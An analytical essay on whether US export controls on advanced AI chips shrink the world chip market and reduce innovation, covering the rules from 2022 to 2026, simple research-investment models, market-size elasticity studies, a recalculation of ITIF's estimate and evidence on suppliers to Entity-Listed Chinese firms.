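# Do Restrictions on AI Chips Shrink the World Technology Economy and Reduce Innovation?

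## The claim and the controls it concerns

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best known ones, such as the H100. Since October 2022, the United States has had export controls on the most advanced AI chips, so sellers need a government licence to export listed products to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licences. China is the main target, but several of the rules apply well beyond China.

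Chip makers, their trade associations and some economists object that the controls do damage far outside the targeted countries. They argue that fewer permitted buyers mean a smaller market and less money for research, which eventually leaves consumers worse off. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what shrinks, which they do not always specify.

### What the critics of the controls argue

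The broadest version of the claim came from Nvidia in January 2025, just after the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said the rule "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide". He argued that companies, start-ups and universities everywhere already build on American computing, that competition had kept the United States ahead, and that the rule covered technology already present in ordinary gaming PCs. He did not estimate how much growth or innovation was at risk.

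The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, objected the same day. Its warning was narrower than Nvidia's. SIA (2025) said the rule could do lasting damage to the American economy by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Three months later, in formal comments to the government, SIA (2025) also disputed its assurance that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The association had made similar arguments for years. In August 2020, after an earlier tightening of the rules, it said that sales of non-sensitive products to China drive semiconductor research. In its first response to the October 2022 controls, SIA (2022) accepted the security goal and asked the government to limit "unintended harm to U.S. innovation".

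The clearest explanation of why sales should drive research is in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive*, published in 2023 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington policy institute. Chip firms spend most of their money before they sell anything. ITIF imagines a firm that spends $400,000 up front and then $10,000 on each chip, which it sells for about $14,500. (ITIF prints $14,450, but its results fit the rounder figure.) Each sale contributes $4,500 towards the initial outlay, so the firm breaks even at 89 chips. It earns $50,000 if it sells 100. If export controls hold it to 75, it loses $62,500, and its average cost per chip rises from $14,000 to $15,333. The firm may also have to put 20% of its revenue, or $2,900 per chip, into new research to keep up with competitors. Each sale then contributes only $1,600 towards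 the initial outlay, and the firm must sell 250 chips to break even.

The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why chip makers care so much about volume. But ITIF assumes the drop from 100 chips to 75. The example doesn't show that an actual control would cut a firm's sales by a quarter, or that no other buyer would take the 25 chips.

Oracle sells software and rents out computing power. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) wrote that the Diffusion Rule would shrink the global chip market open to American firms by 80%, to the benefit of Chinese companies, but he showed no calculation for the figure. Oracle, Nvidia and the SIA's members may be right, but they all had revenue at stake, which is a reason to look for independent estimates.

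Defenders of the controls answer that security justifies them. In Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the Diffusion Rule would help keep the most advanced AI from foreign adversaries while letting partner countries share its benefits. The AI developer Anthropic wanted the rule kept and strengthened because it expected extremely powerful AI systems within a few years and did not want America's rivals to turn them into weapons.

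### What "shrink" can mean

A market can shrink in at least three senses. The firms subject to the controls may sell less. The world as a whole may spend less on chips. Or people may end up worse off, either because consumers get less for their money (lower consumer welfare) or because all firms and countries together produce less new technology (lower total innovation). Critics often assume that lost sales lead to lost innovation.

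A ban that reduces an American chipmaker's sales need not reduce world sales or research spending. Suppose two firms sell equally good chips at $10,000 each. An American firm sells 80 a year, including 20 in a country to which the US government then bans sales. A foreign rival sells 20 a year elsewhere and has spare factory capacity. After the ban, the American firm's former customers buy their 20 chips from the rival. The American firm's revenue falls from $800,000 to $600,000, while the rival's rises from $200,000 to $400,000. World sales stay at $1 million, and every buyer gets as many chips as before, at the same quality and price. If both firms spend a fifth of their revenue on research, world research spending stays at $200,000, but $40,000 of it moves abroad.

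Different assumptions give different answers. If the rival's chip does half the work for the same price, world sales still come to $1 million, but buyers in the barred country get half as much computing power. If the rival has no spare capacity and nobody else wants the 20 American chips, world sales fall and some users go without chips. If other customers are waiting for American chips, the American firm may lose no sales.

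Much of the industry's case concerns the fortunes of American firms, and little of it concerns the size of the world market. Glueck predicts that the market will pass to Chinese suppliers, which would be a transfer. ITIF likewise expects controls to give Chinese chip makers more scale, and so more profit to invest in their next generation of chips. Benjamin Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told TechNewsWorld that controls would in the long term cause other countries to develop their own hardware and models. Lee counted that as a possible loss to American leadership, but it would add to the technology that other countries produce. A transfer can still leave the world worse off if the firm that loses the revenue would have used it better than the firm that gains it. But that needs separate evidence, as does Nvidia's claim about growth "worldwide".

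### Who designs, makes and equips AI chips

In the example, the foreign rival had equally good chips and spare factory space. In the real industry, both are scarce because each stage of production depends on a few companies.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) put its share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip behind most AI work, at over 80%. AMD is its main American competitor, large cloud companies such as Google design chips for their own use, and Huawei leads in China. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is mostly TSMC in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix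 and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory.

Foundries and memory makers buy their equipment from another small group of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the scanners that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and it is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet models needed for the finest patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply many of the other tools.

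This concentration arises partly because chips are hard to make. Isaacs (2025), who testified to the US Senate for the SIA, said that producing a single wafer, the thin disc of semiconductor material that carries the chips, takes hundreds of steps. High costs explain much of the rest. ITIF quotes estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs about $540 million, against $175 million for the older 10-nanometre generation, and that building the factory module for it costs $5.4 billion, against $1.7 billion. Only a firm with very large sales can recover such sums, and its profits then pay for the next generation while smaller competitors drop out. A foundry that has processed more wafers has also learned to spoil fewer of them, which extends its lead. In design, software similarly protects the leader, since programmers have spent years writing for Nvidia's CUDA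 platform and would have to rework their code to leave it.

This concentration matters to the argument about shrinking markets in two ways. A customer who loses access to Nvidia's chips cannot quickly find an equal substitute, so a control may well reduce the customer's computing power. And because there are so few companies at each stage, and nearly all of them use American technology, the US government can control products that never enter the United States.

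### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product with no American parts can still fall under the rule if it was made from an American design, or with American design software or American-designed equipment. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to ship a controlled chip from Taiwan to China. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive specified US goods only under licence.

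The AI chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued licence requirements for advanced chips bound for China, computers containing them, and the tools and American specialists' help that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. The rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore avoid the restrictions by slowing the interconnect on chips for its Chinese customers without reducing their computing power, and it did so.

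The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later, on 17 October 2023, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The new test replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area. To stop resale to China, BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, and it added 13 organisations to the Entity List. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and a wider range of chipmaking tools, and added another 140 names to the Entity List.

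The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a much larger step. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would have faced no restrictions, and orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips would have needed no licence, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*. Most other countries would have faced caps on their purchases. Fortune listed Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among them, and noted that governments could negotiate higher caps. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The most sweeping predictions of harm therefore concern a rule that was never enforced. Sales and research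 figures cannot test those predictions directly, so the evidence has to come from the narrower controls.

Policy towards China itself changed direction more than once in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In July the government said it would grant those licences. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip.

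The formal H200 rule, which followed on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips going to China or Macau (Federal Register, 2026). To qualify, an exporter must have an independent American laboratory test samples before export. Its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. It must also certify that no American customer's order will be delayed and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American users. The officials who wrote these limits evidently thought that chips might be scarce.

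BIS dealt with the two remaining gaps in 2026. The first concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS guidance of 31 May confirmed that advanced chips need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) noted that Trump officials disputed whether this gap had ever existed. The second was remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country. Remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to a think-tank estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

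The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which works out at about 16,000 units per chip. This is low compared with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government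 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if suppliers report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of countries, which other law firms' summaries do not. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

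BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) had opposed the bill in much the same terms as the Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would lead the United States to finish second in the global AI race.

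Congress may soon add other restrictions. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None is law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would tighten limits on the tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell to China. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under the January licences, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the company as newly open to government limits on exports to US adversaries.

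### How researchers isolate the effect of a rule

These rules arrived during the chip industry's largest boom, so simply comparing sales before and after a rule is nearly useless for measuring its effect. Sales have to be compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Suppose a firm's sales rise from $100 million to $130 million in the year after a control. If they would otherwise have reached $150 million, the control cost the firm $20 million in sales, even though its sales grew. If its factories could not have made more than $130 million worth of chips anyway, the control cost it nothing. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from earlier trends, an economic model or firms that the rule did not affect. Two studies of the same control can disagree simply because they chose different counterfactuals. Estimates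 also depend on the alternative policy, since "no controls at all" and "the previous year's controls" are different baselines.

Difference-in-differences is the most common way to build a counterfactual from other firms. The researcher compares the change over time in a group that the rule affected with the change in a similar group that it did not affect. If research spending rose by $10 million at firms with many Chinese customers and by $25 million at firms with few, the estimated effect of the rule is minus $15 million. This method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which researchers usually check by looking at the years before it. It also requires that the rule did not affect the comparison group, which is doubtful for chips because a customer that one firm loses may go to another. In the two-firm example above, the American firm lost $200,000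 and its rival gained $200,000, so the world market did not shrink. A researcher who used the rival as the comparison group would report an effect of minus $400,000, twice the American firm's actual loss.

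## How a smaller market could lead to less research

### Why chip makers depend on volume

The cost of designing a chip is fixed, however many chips the company sells. McKinsey estimated that a 5-nanometre design costs $540 million, which is $5,400 per chip if the company sells 100,000 chips and $540 per chip if it sells a million.

Manufacturing costs follow the same pattern. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) found that equipment, including its upkeep and the building around it, averages 84% of TSMC's cost of making a wafer. That share rose from 78.6% for the 130-nanometre generation to 88.2% for 5-nanometre chips, while labour's share fell from 6.0% to 2.1%. A foundry pays for its machines even when they are idle, so an extra wafer costs little beyond the materials if the factory has spare capacity. Equipping a factory also costs about 26% more with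 each new generation.

Higher sales spread a chip factory's equipment costs over more wafers only until the factory is full, because making more wafers then requires more machines. The effect is also weaker for Nvidia, which owns no factories. The foundry that makes its chips includes equipment costs in the price of every wafer, so Nvidia's manufacturing bill grows with each chip it sells. Nvidia needs volume mainly to recover what it spends on design and software.

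Research is a fixed cost, and a firm can use the results in every chip it sells. Suppose a discovery lets a firm charge $100 more per chip. The discovery brings in $10 million if the firm sells 100,000 chips and $7.5 million if it sells 75,000, but the research costs the same in either case. Firms therefore tend to do more research when they expect a larger market. Economists call this the market-size effect, and most of the argument that export controls reduce innovation depends on it.

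### Incentive and cash

The argument that a smaller market could lead to less research is older than the AI chip controls. BCG's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020) described a "virtuous innovation cycle" in which global sales fund the research that keeps American firms ahead of competitors. Lost sales can reduce research in two different ways.

One way a smaller market could reduce research is by weakening the incentive to invest in it. Suppose a chip maker is considering a research project that would cost $100 million and bring in $120 million, including $30 million from China. If the government closes the Chinese market for good, the project would bring in only $90 million, so the firm drops it even if it has enough cash to fund it.

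The other is the cash channel. Suppose instead that the government bars sales of the firm's current chips but not of the ones the project would produce. The project is still worth $120 million. A firm with ample savings goes ahead, but one without savings has to borrow. If lenders want $25 million for the risk, that firm gives up a project that was worth doing. The cash channel therefore matters only for firms that cannot raise money cheaply.

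*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) draws the same distinction between expected profit and current revenue for drug companies. If firms could always borrow at a fair price, they would choose research projects only for their expected future profit, and this year's revenue would not matter. In practice, outside money often costs more than a firm's own, so current revenue can matter too. The two effects are hard to separate in data because a firm with high sales today can usually expect them to continue.

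The cash and incentive channels differ in timing. The cash channel begins when sales fall and ends when they recover. The incentive channel depends on what managers expect, so a firm may cut research before it loses any orders, or not cut it at all if it thinks the ban will be short. The US government's quick reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 gave managers little reason to treat such decisions as permanent.

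Miao found that TSMC was the only large foundry that consistently earned an operating profit, while its competitors' margins were often close to zero or negative. Losing sales could well leave those competitors short of cash and force them to cut research. This is much less plausible for Nvidia, which is highly profitable, even though the AI chip controls hit its products most directly.

Past downturns also suggest that American chip firms can usually keep paying for research. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025), sales fell steeply in 2001 and 2002, but research spending held up better and rose as a share of revenue. The association attributes this to the industry's commitment to future technology. The firms presumably also expected their customers to come back, so the episode is a poor guide to how they would respond if a government closed a large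 market permanently.

### How much research is worth doing

A small model makes the incentive channel precise. A firm spends an amount R on research, which improves its products by A·R^b. Here A measures how productive the research is, and b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the returns diminish. If b is close to 1, the last dollar of research is almost as useful as the first. If b is close to 0, extra spending soon achieves very little. The firm's sales equal the size of its market, M, times the improvement, and it keeps a fraction m of those sales as its margin. After paying for the research, its profit is:

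m·M·A·R^b − R

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar of research brings in exactly one dollar of margin. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to R equal to zero gives that condition:

b·m·M·A·R^(b−1) = 1

Solving for R gives the best level of research spending:

R* = (b·A·m·M)^(1/(1−b))

Because b is between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1, so research spending falls by a larger percentage than the market does.

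With b = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If the market shrinks by 10%, research spending falls to 0.9² = 0.81 of its former level, a cut of 19%. Research output is proportional to the square root of spending, so it falls to √0.81 = 0.9 of its former level, a cut of 10%.

Suppose that m·M·A equals 20, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The firm spends $100 million on research and earns a margin of $200 million, which leaves it $100 million. When the market shrinks by 10%, the 20 becomes 18. If the firm still spent $100 million, its last dollar of research would bring back only 90 cents, so it cuts spending to $81 million, where the last dollar brings back a full dollar. The $19 million it saves was the least productive part of its research, so output falls by less than spending.

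Under the formula, moving sales from one firm to another can also reduce world research, even if total sales stay the same. In the earlier example, a ban shifted 20 sales from an American firm to an equally good foreign rival, so their sales went from 80 and 20 to 60 and 40. World research didn't change because both firms always spent a fifth of their sales on it. If each firm instead chooses its research by the formula, with b = 0.5 and the same A and m, its spending is proportional to the square of its sales. The total then falls from 6,400 + 400 = 6,800 to 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200, or by 24%. With b = 0.2 it falls by only 5%. Research falls because the American firm could use each discovery in 80 chips before the ban, and afterwards neither firm can use one in more than 60.

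This argument is better for the critics than lost revenue alone, because it applies even when a foreign competitor replaces every barred chip. But it assumes that the firms do not learn from each other. It also leaves out the effect of competition, which may lead a firm with a strong rival close behind to do more research to stay ahead.

### Evidence from medicines and exports

The size of the effect depends on b, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in innovation that follows a 1% change in market size. In the model, the elasticity of research output is b/(1−b), which is 1 when b is 0.5 and 0.25 when b is 0.2. Estimating it is difficult mainly because better products also create larger markets, so a good study needs a change in market size that innovation did not cause.

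The best known example is Acemoglu and Linn's 2004 paper *Market Size in Innovation*, which used the ageing of the American population to estimate how market size affects the development of new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, demand shifted from medicines for the young to medicines for the middle-aged, for reasons unrelated to progress in pharmacology. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

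That figure is large because it is measured against the "potential" market, meaning the market that age and income alone would predict. In another data set, Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. Innovation therefore grew roughly in proportion to the actual market, an elasticity of about 1. Their results also suggest that drug research responds to changes in demand 10 to 20 years before they happen. Sales that far in the future cannot have paid for the research, which suggests that market size affected it through incentives rather than available cash.

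Dubois and colleagues used worldwide drug revenues instead of American ones and found a much smaller effect. To isolate changes in demand, they used national income and the number of deaths from each class of disease. A 10% larger market brought only about 2.5% more new drugs, or one new drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They suggest that new entrants compete away part of the gain, or that companies have already found the easiest drugs. Most of the earlier estimates they review are nearer 5% for the same increase in market size, though some are well above 10%. One study they cite found that a 1% rise in drug prices increased research spending by 0.58%. The model implies a response of more than 1%, so it may exaggerate how strongly firms react, at least in the short run.

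Medicines are an imperfect guide to chips because drug makers face years of clinical trials and regulatory approval, and their patents protect a product for much longer than a chip stays at the frontier. Manufacturing exports are a closer comparison. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) follows French manufacturers from the mid-1990s to 2012 and measures how demand changed for the products each firm already sold in each country. A 1% change in export demand changed the number of new inventions these firms patented by 0.81%.

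French firms' sales and employment responded to demand at once, but their patents took two to five years to respond. If chip makers are similar, the effect of the October 2022 controls on inventions would appear between late 2024 and late 2027. This delay is a reason for caution about early findings of no impact, such as the one in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* The patent response came entirely from firms with above-median productivity. Export controls on advanced chips restrict highly productive firms such as Nvidia and AMD, so the average response may understate the effect on them.

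The model can translate these elasticities into the effect of a market that is 10% smaller:

| Study | Elasticity of innovation | Implied b | Change in research spending | Change in research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.20 | −12% | −3% |
| Aghion and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.45 | −17% | −8% |
| Acemoglu and Linn | about 1 | 0.50 | −19% | −10% |

The studies imply fairly similar cuts in research spending but very different losses of new technology. The number of research dollars lost, which the industry usually cites, is therefore a rather poor measure of lost innovation.

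Coelli, Moxnes and Ulltveit-Moe (2022), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, attribute about 7% of the growth in knowledge creation during the 1990s to trade reforms. Part of the gain came from better access to foreign markets and part from stronger import competition. A chip control takes market access away from American sellers and shields Chinese chip makers from a competitor, so on this evidence it could reduce innovation in both countries. But the reforms covered whole economies, so they are weak evidence about a rule that covers only a few types of processor.

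Nobody appears to have published a comparable elasticity for chips. The closest work is Miao's model of the foundries, which draws on their record of moving between generations. More than 90% of those moves since 2003 were to the very next generation. Prices fall quickly after a new generation appears, but the cost of building capacity for it does not, so the first firm to arrive earns most of the profit. A larger market therefore gives a firm near the front a strong incentive to advance, but only a weak one to a firm several steps behind.

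Miao also simulated a policy that keeps leading foreign foundries from building factories in China and limits the spread of their technology to Chinese firms. Less access to foreign know-how slowed the Chinese firms down. But if trade broke down, foreign firms would lose the Chinese market and Chinese firms would have it to themselves, which gave the Chinese firms more reason to invest. Which effect was stronger depended on the size of the Chinese market, the likelihood of a breakdown in trade and how well the limits on technology worked.

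### ITIF's estimate for chips

In November 2025, ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimated how much less American chip firms would spend on research if they lost all their sales to customers in China. World chip sales were $630.5 billion in 2024. Customers in China bought 24% of the total, or $151.3 billion, and American firms supplied 50.7% of that, or $76.7 billion. American chip firms spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so ITIF multiplied $76.7 billion by 17.7% and found that they would spend about $14 billion less, a fall of 24% from $56.2 billion.

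Sales to China make up 24% of American chip firms' revenue. ITIF assumes that firms spend a fixed share of revenue on research, so losing those sales would cut research by 24% as well. The 24% cut therefore follows from the assumption and is not evidence of how firms behave. The dollar figure depends on the source used for research's share of revenue. ITIF uses 17.7%, which comes from a European comparison of company research budgets reprinted by the Semiconductor Industry Association. The association's own calculation, based on American company filings, puts total research at $70.0 billion, or 22% of revenue. Using that total, the loss would be about $17 billion, which is still 24% of research spending.

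ITIF calls the fixed share conservative, arguing that firms usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. But in 2001 and 2002 they spent a larger share. The assumption is still reasonable for a permanent loss, because a firm that follows the formula above spends the fraction b·m of its sales on research whatever the size of its market.

Unlike ITIF's estimate, the formula also includes the sales a firm loses in its remaining markets when less research makes its products weaker. With b = 0.2, a permanent 24% fall in the size of American firms' market would reduce their research spending by 29% and their research output by 7%. With b = 0.5, spending would fall by 42% and output by 24%. ITIF may therefore have understated the loss of spending from a permanent closure, even though the loss of new technology could be much smaller than its headline suggests.

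ITIF acknowledges that a complete closure is hypothetical. The actual controls cover advanced chips and the tools to make them, whereas the $76.7 billion includes memory, sensors and the simple components in cars and washing machines. ITIF also models losses of 50%, 25% and 10% of American sales to China, which would reduce American research spending by about $7 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. It labels the 10% case "Entity List", but it assumed that figure rather than measuring the sales lost to the Entity List.

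The boom has also made the chip market grow faster than ITIF's model assumes. ITIF projects the world market from its average growth between 2005 and 2024, which implies sales of about $825 billion five years after the break with China. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that sales had already reached $795.6 billion in 2025. Shares calculated from 2024 sales may therefore be out of date.

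### From American research to world research

ITIF estimates a loss for American firms, but its figures show no loss of world sales because it assumes that firms in other countries would gain all the sales that American firms lose, in proportion to their current shares of the market for each type of chip. Those firms would spend part of their new revenue on research, which ITIF leaves out of its headline figure. This spending is easy to estimate because the Semiconductor Industry Association lists the share of revenue that chip firms in the main chip-making countries spend on research. For the remaining countries, the calculation below uses the average of the other five.

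| Where the sales go | Sales gained ($ billion) | Research intensity | Extra research ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 20.6 | 11.8% | 2.43 |
| European Union | 15.3 | 10.8% | 1.65 |
| Taiwan | 14.1 | 11.5% | 1.62 |
| Japan | 12.3 | 5.7% | 0.70 |
| Mainland China | 9.1 | 9.2% | 0.84 |
| Other countries | 5.3 | 10.1% (assumed) | 0.54 |
| Total | 76.7 | | 7.78 |

American firms spend $13.6 billion less and foreign firms spend $7.8 billion more, so world research falls by $5.8 billion. Applying the same research intensities to each country's 2024 sales puts world chip research at about $88 billion, so the fall is between 6% and 7%. The loss arises because American firms spend a larger share of their revenue on research than anyone else. It is less than half of ITIF's $14 billion, and the percentage fall is far below 24%. In the 10% case, world research would fall by about $0.6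 billion, or less than 1%.

The estimate of world research is rough, but it implies that American firms do 64% of the world's chip research, which is fairly close to an independent estimate. In 2023 figures from the research firm TechInsights, published by DIGITIMES, the Americas have 62% after subtracting the shares of Asia-Pacific, Europe and Japan. The loss is larger if we use the higher figure for American research from company filings, $70.0 billion, and keep the other countries' figures the same. World research then falls by $9 billion, or 9%.

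The recalculation keeps ITIF's assumption that the United States does not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so that foreign firms can replace American ones. But that rule has been central to the AI chip controls. If Washington applied it to all chips, few foreign firms could replace the American ones, because nearly all foreign firms use American technology. Chinese firms would have to replace most of the lost American sales, and to replace all of them they would need to increase their own sales from $28 billion to $105 billion. If no firm replaced any of the lost sales, world chip sales would fall by 12% and world research spending by the full $13.6 billion, or 15%.

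ITIF's division of the gains is also approximate. ITIF assumes that American firms have the same 50.7% share of Chinese purchases of every type of chip, but by its own figures they have only 25% of the world memory market, so it probably assigns too much of the lost revenue to memory, and therefore to South Korea. Correcting this would change the world total only slightly, because research intensities in South Korea, Taiwan and Europe are so similar.

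A larger uncertainty is whether a research dollar achieves as much in one firm as in another. Miao estimates that a foundry behind the leader pays 22% of what the leader paid for the same advance, because it can learn from the leader. If sales move to such firms, some of their extra research will reproduce technology that already exists, and total innovation will fall by more than total spending. This is less of a concern for memory chips, where Samsung and SK Hynix are already at the frontier, than for logic chips, which include AI processors and where ITIF puts the American share of the world market at 65%.

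## What suppliers lost in sales and research when customers were barred

ITIF had to assume how many sales American chip firms would lose. The Entity List provides real cases, because with each new listing some American firms lose a customer while others in the same industry are unaffected.

### Suppliers of listed Chinese companies

The most detailed comparison is *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025). It starts from 732 Chinese organisations, about a third of them universities or institutes, on three BIS lists: the Entity List; the Military End User List, for buyers that might pass goods to the armed forces; and the Unverified List, for buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. The researchers searched a commercial database of supply relationships and found 176 American firms that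 were selling to one of these organisations when BIS listed it, or had been within the previous year. Most made electronics or industrial machinery.

Accounts were available for 126 of these suppliers. The researchers followed each one from three years before a customer's first listing to three years after, and compared it with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had not lost a customer to a listing. The comparison firms could not take over the barred customer because the restrictions applied to every American seller, so this comparison largely avoids the double counting in the earlier two-firm example.

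Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison firms, and employment fell by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, although that estimate is less certain. Capital spending did not change significantly. Banks became more cautious. Their term loans to affected suppliers fell by almost half and carried higher interest rates and shorter maturities, while credit lines hardly changed. Outside funding therefore became scarcer just as sales fell, which is when the cash channel matters most.

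Two choices in the method limit how reliable these figures are. The researchers left out 17 of 156 cases because the first listing of a customer was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Choosing cases this way tends to select larger losses, though the researchers say that including all the cases gives similar but noisier results. They also used broad industry groups that put chip makers together with makers of household appliances, so some of the comparison firms may have had little in common with the chip makers.

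The accounts end in 2022, the year the AI chip controls began. The results therefore show what happened when BIS named particular customers, such as Huawei, and provide little evidence about the effects of a rule that covers a type of chip for a whole country.

### The missing replacement customers

Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that affected suppliers replaced the customers they lost in the three years after a listing. The suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13% relative to the comparison firms. They gained no significant number of American customers, and customers in Europe and the rest of Asia did not make up a larger share of the total.

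The suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, giving up sales that the rules still allowed. They ended these relationships 50% to 75% more often than the comparison firms did, and the number of new Chinese customers they took on fell by about 40%. The paper reports that fall as 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply 38% to 41%. An American exporter can be liable if its customer passes controlled goods to a listed company, so some suppliers may have decided that an unlisted buyer was not worth the risk. Others may have expected further listings.

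Even this wider retreat from China does not fully explain the 13%. Chinese companies made up 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers beforehand, and their share then fell by roughly a third, or about 3% of all customers. The controls may have caused the rest by damaging the suppliers' business elsewhere, or these suppliers may have been falling behind the comparison firms for some unrelated reason.

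*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, provides independent evidence of wider losses from the restrictions that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. American firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. A firm's products and markets share fixed costs, so losing one market can make others less worthwhile. The paper covers many industries and restrictions on a different country, but it suggests that counting only the barred sales can understate what an exporter loses. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so such effects now concern more trade.

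The customer figures, however, count relationships, not dollars. A chip maker that loses a Chinese buyer and sells twice as much to an existing American one has replaced the lost sales, but appears in the data as a firm with one fewer customer. This matters for AI chips because a few very large cloud companies buy so many of them. The 8.6% fall in revenue shows that the average supplier in this sample did not make up its losses this way, though some may have.

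### What a fall in share price measures

The study's largest figure, $130 billion, is a loss of share value. To estimate it, the researchers used each supplier's past share prices to predict how its shares would have moved with the wider market. They then subtracted that prediction from the actual change to get the abnormal return, which averaged minus 2.5% over the 20 trading days after BIS listed a customer. A supplier would have that return if, for example, its shares rose by 1% when the market's movements implied a rise of 3.5%. Most of the fall came in the first few days and did not reverse.

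The sample contains 250 listings from 2010 to 2022 but only 156 suppliers, because some suppliers had several customers listed. The average loss was 2.5%, or $857 million per supplier. For all 156 suppliers, that totals $134 billion, which the researchers round to $130 billion.

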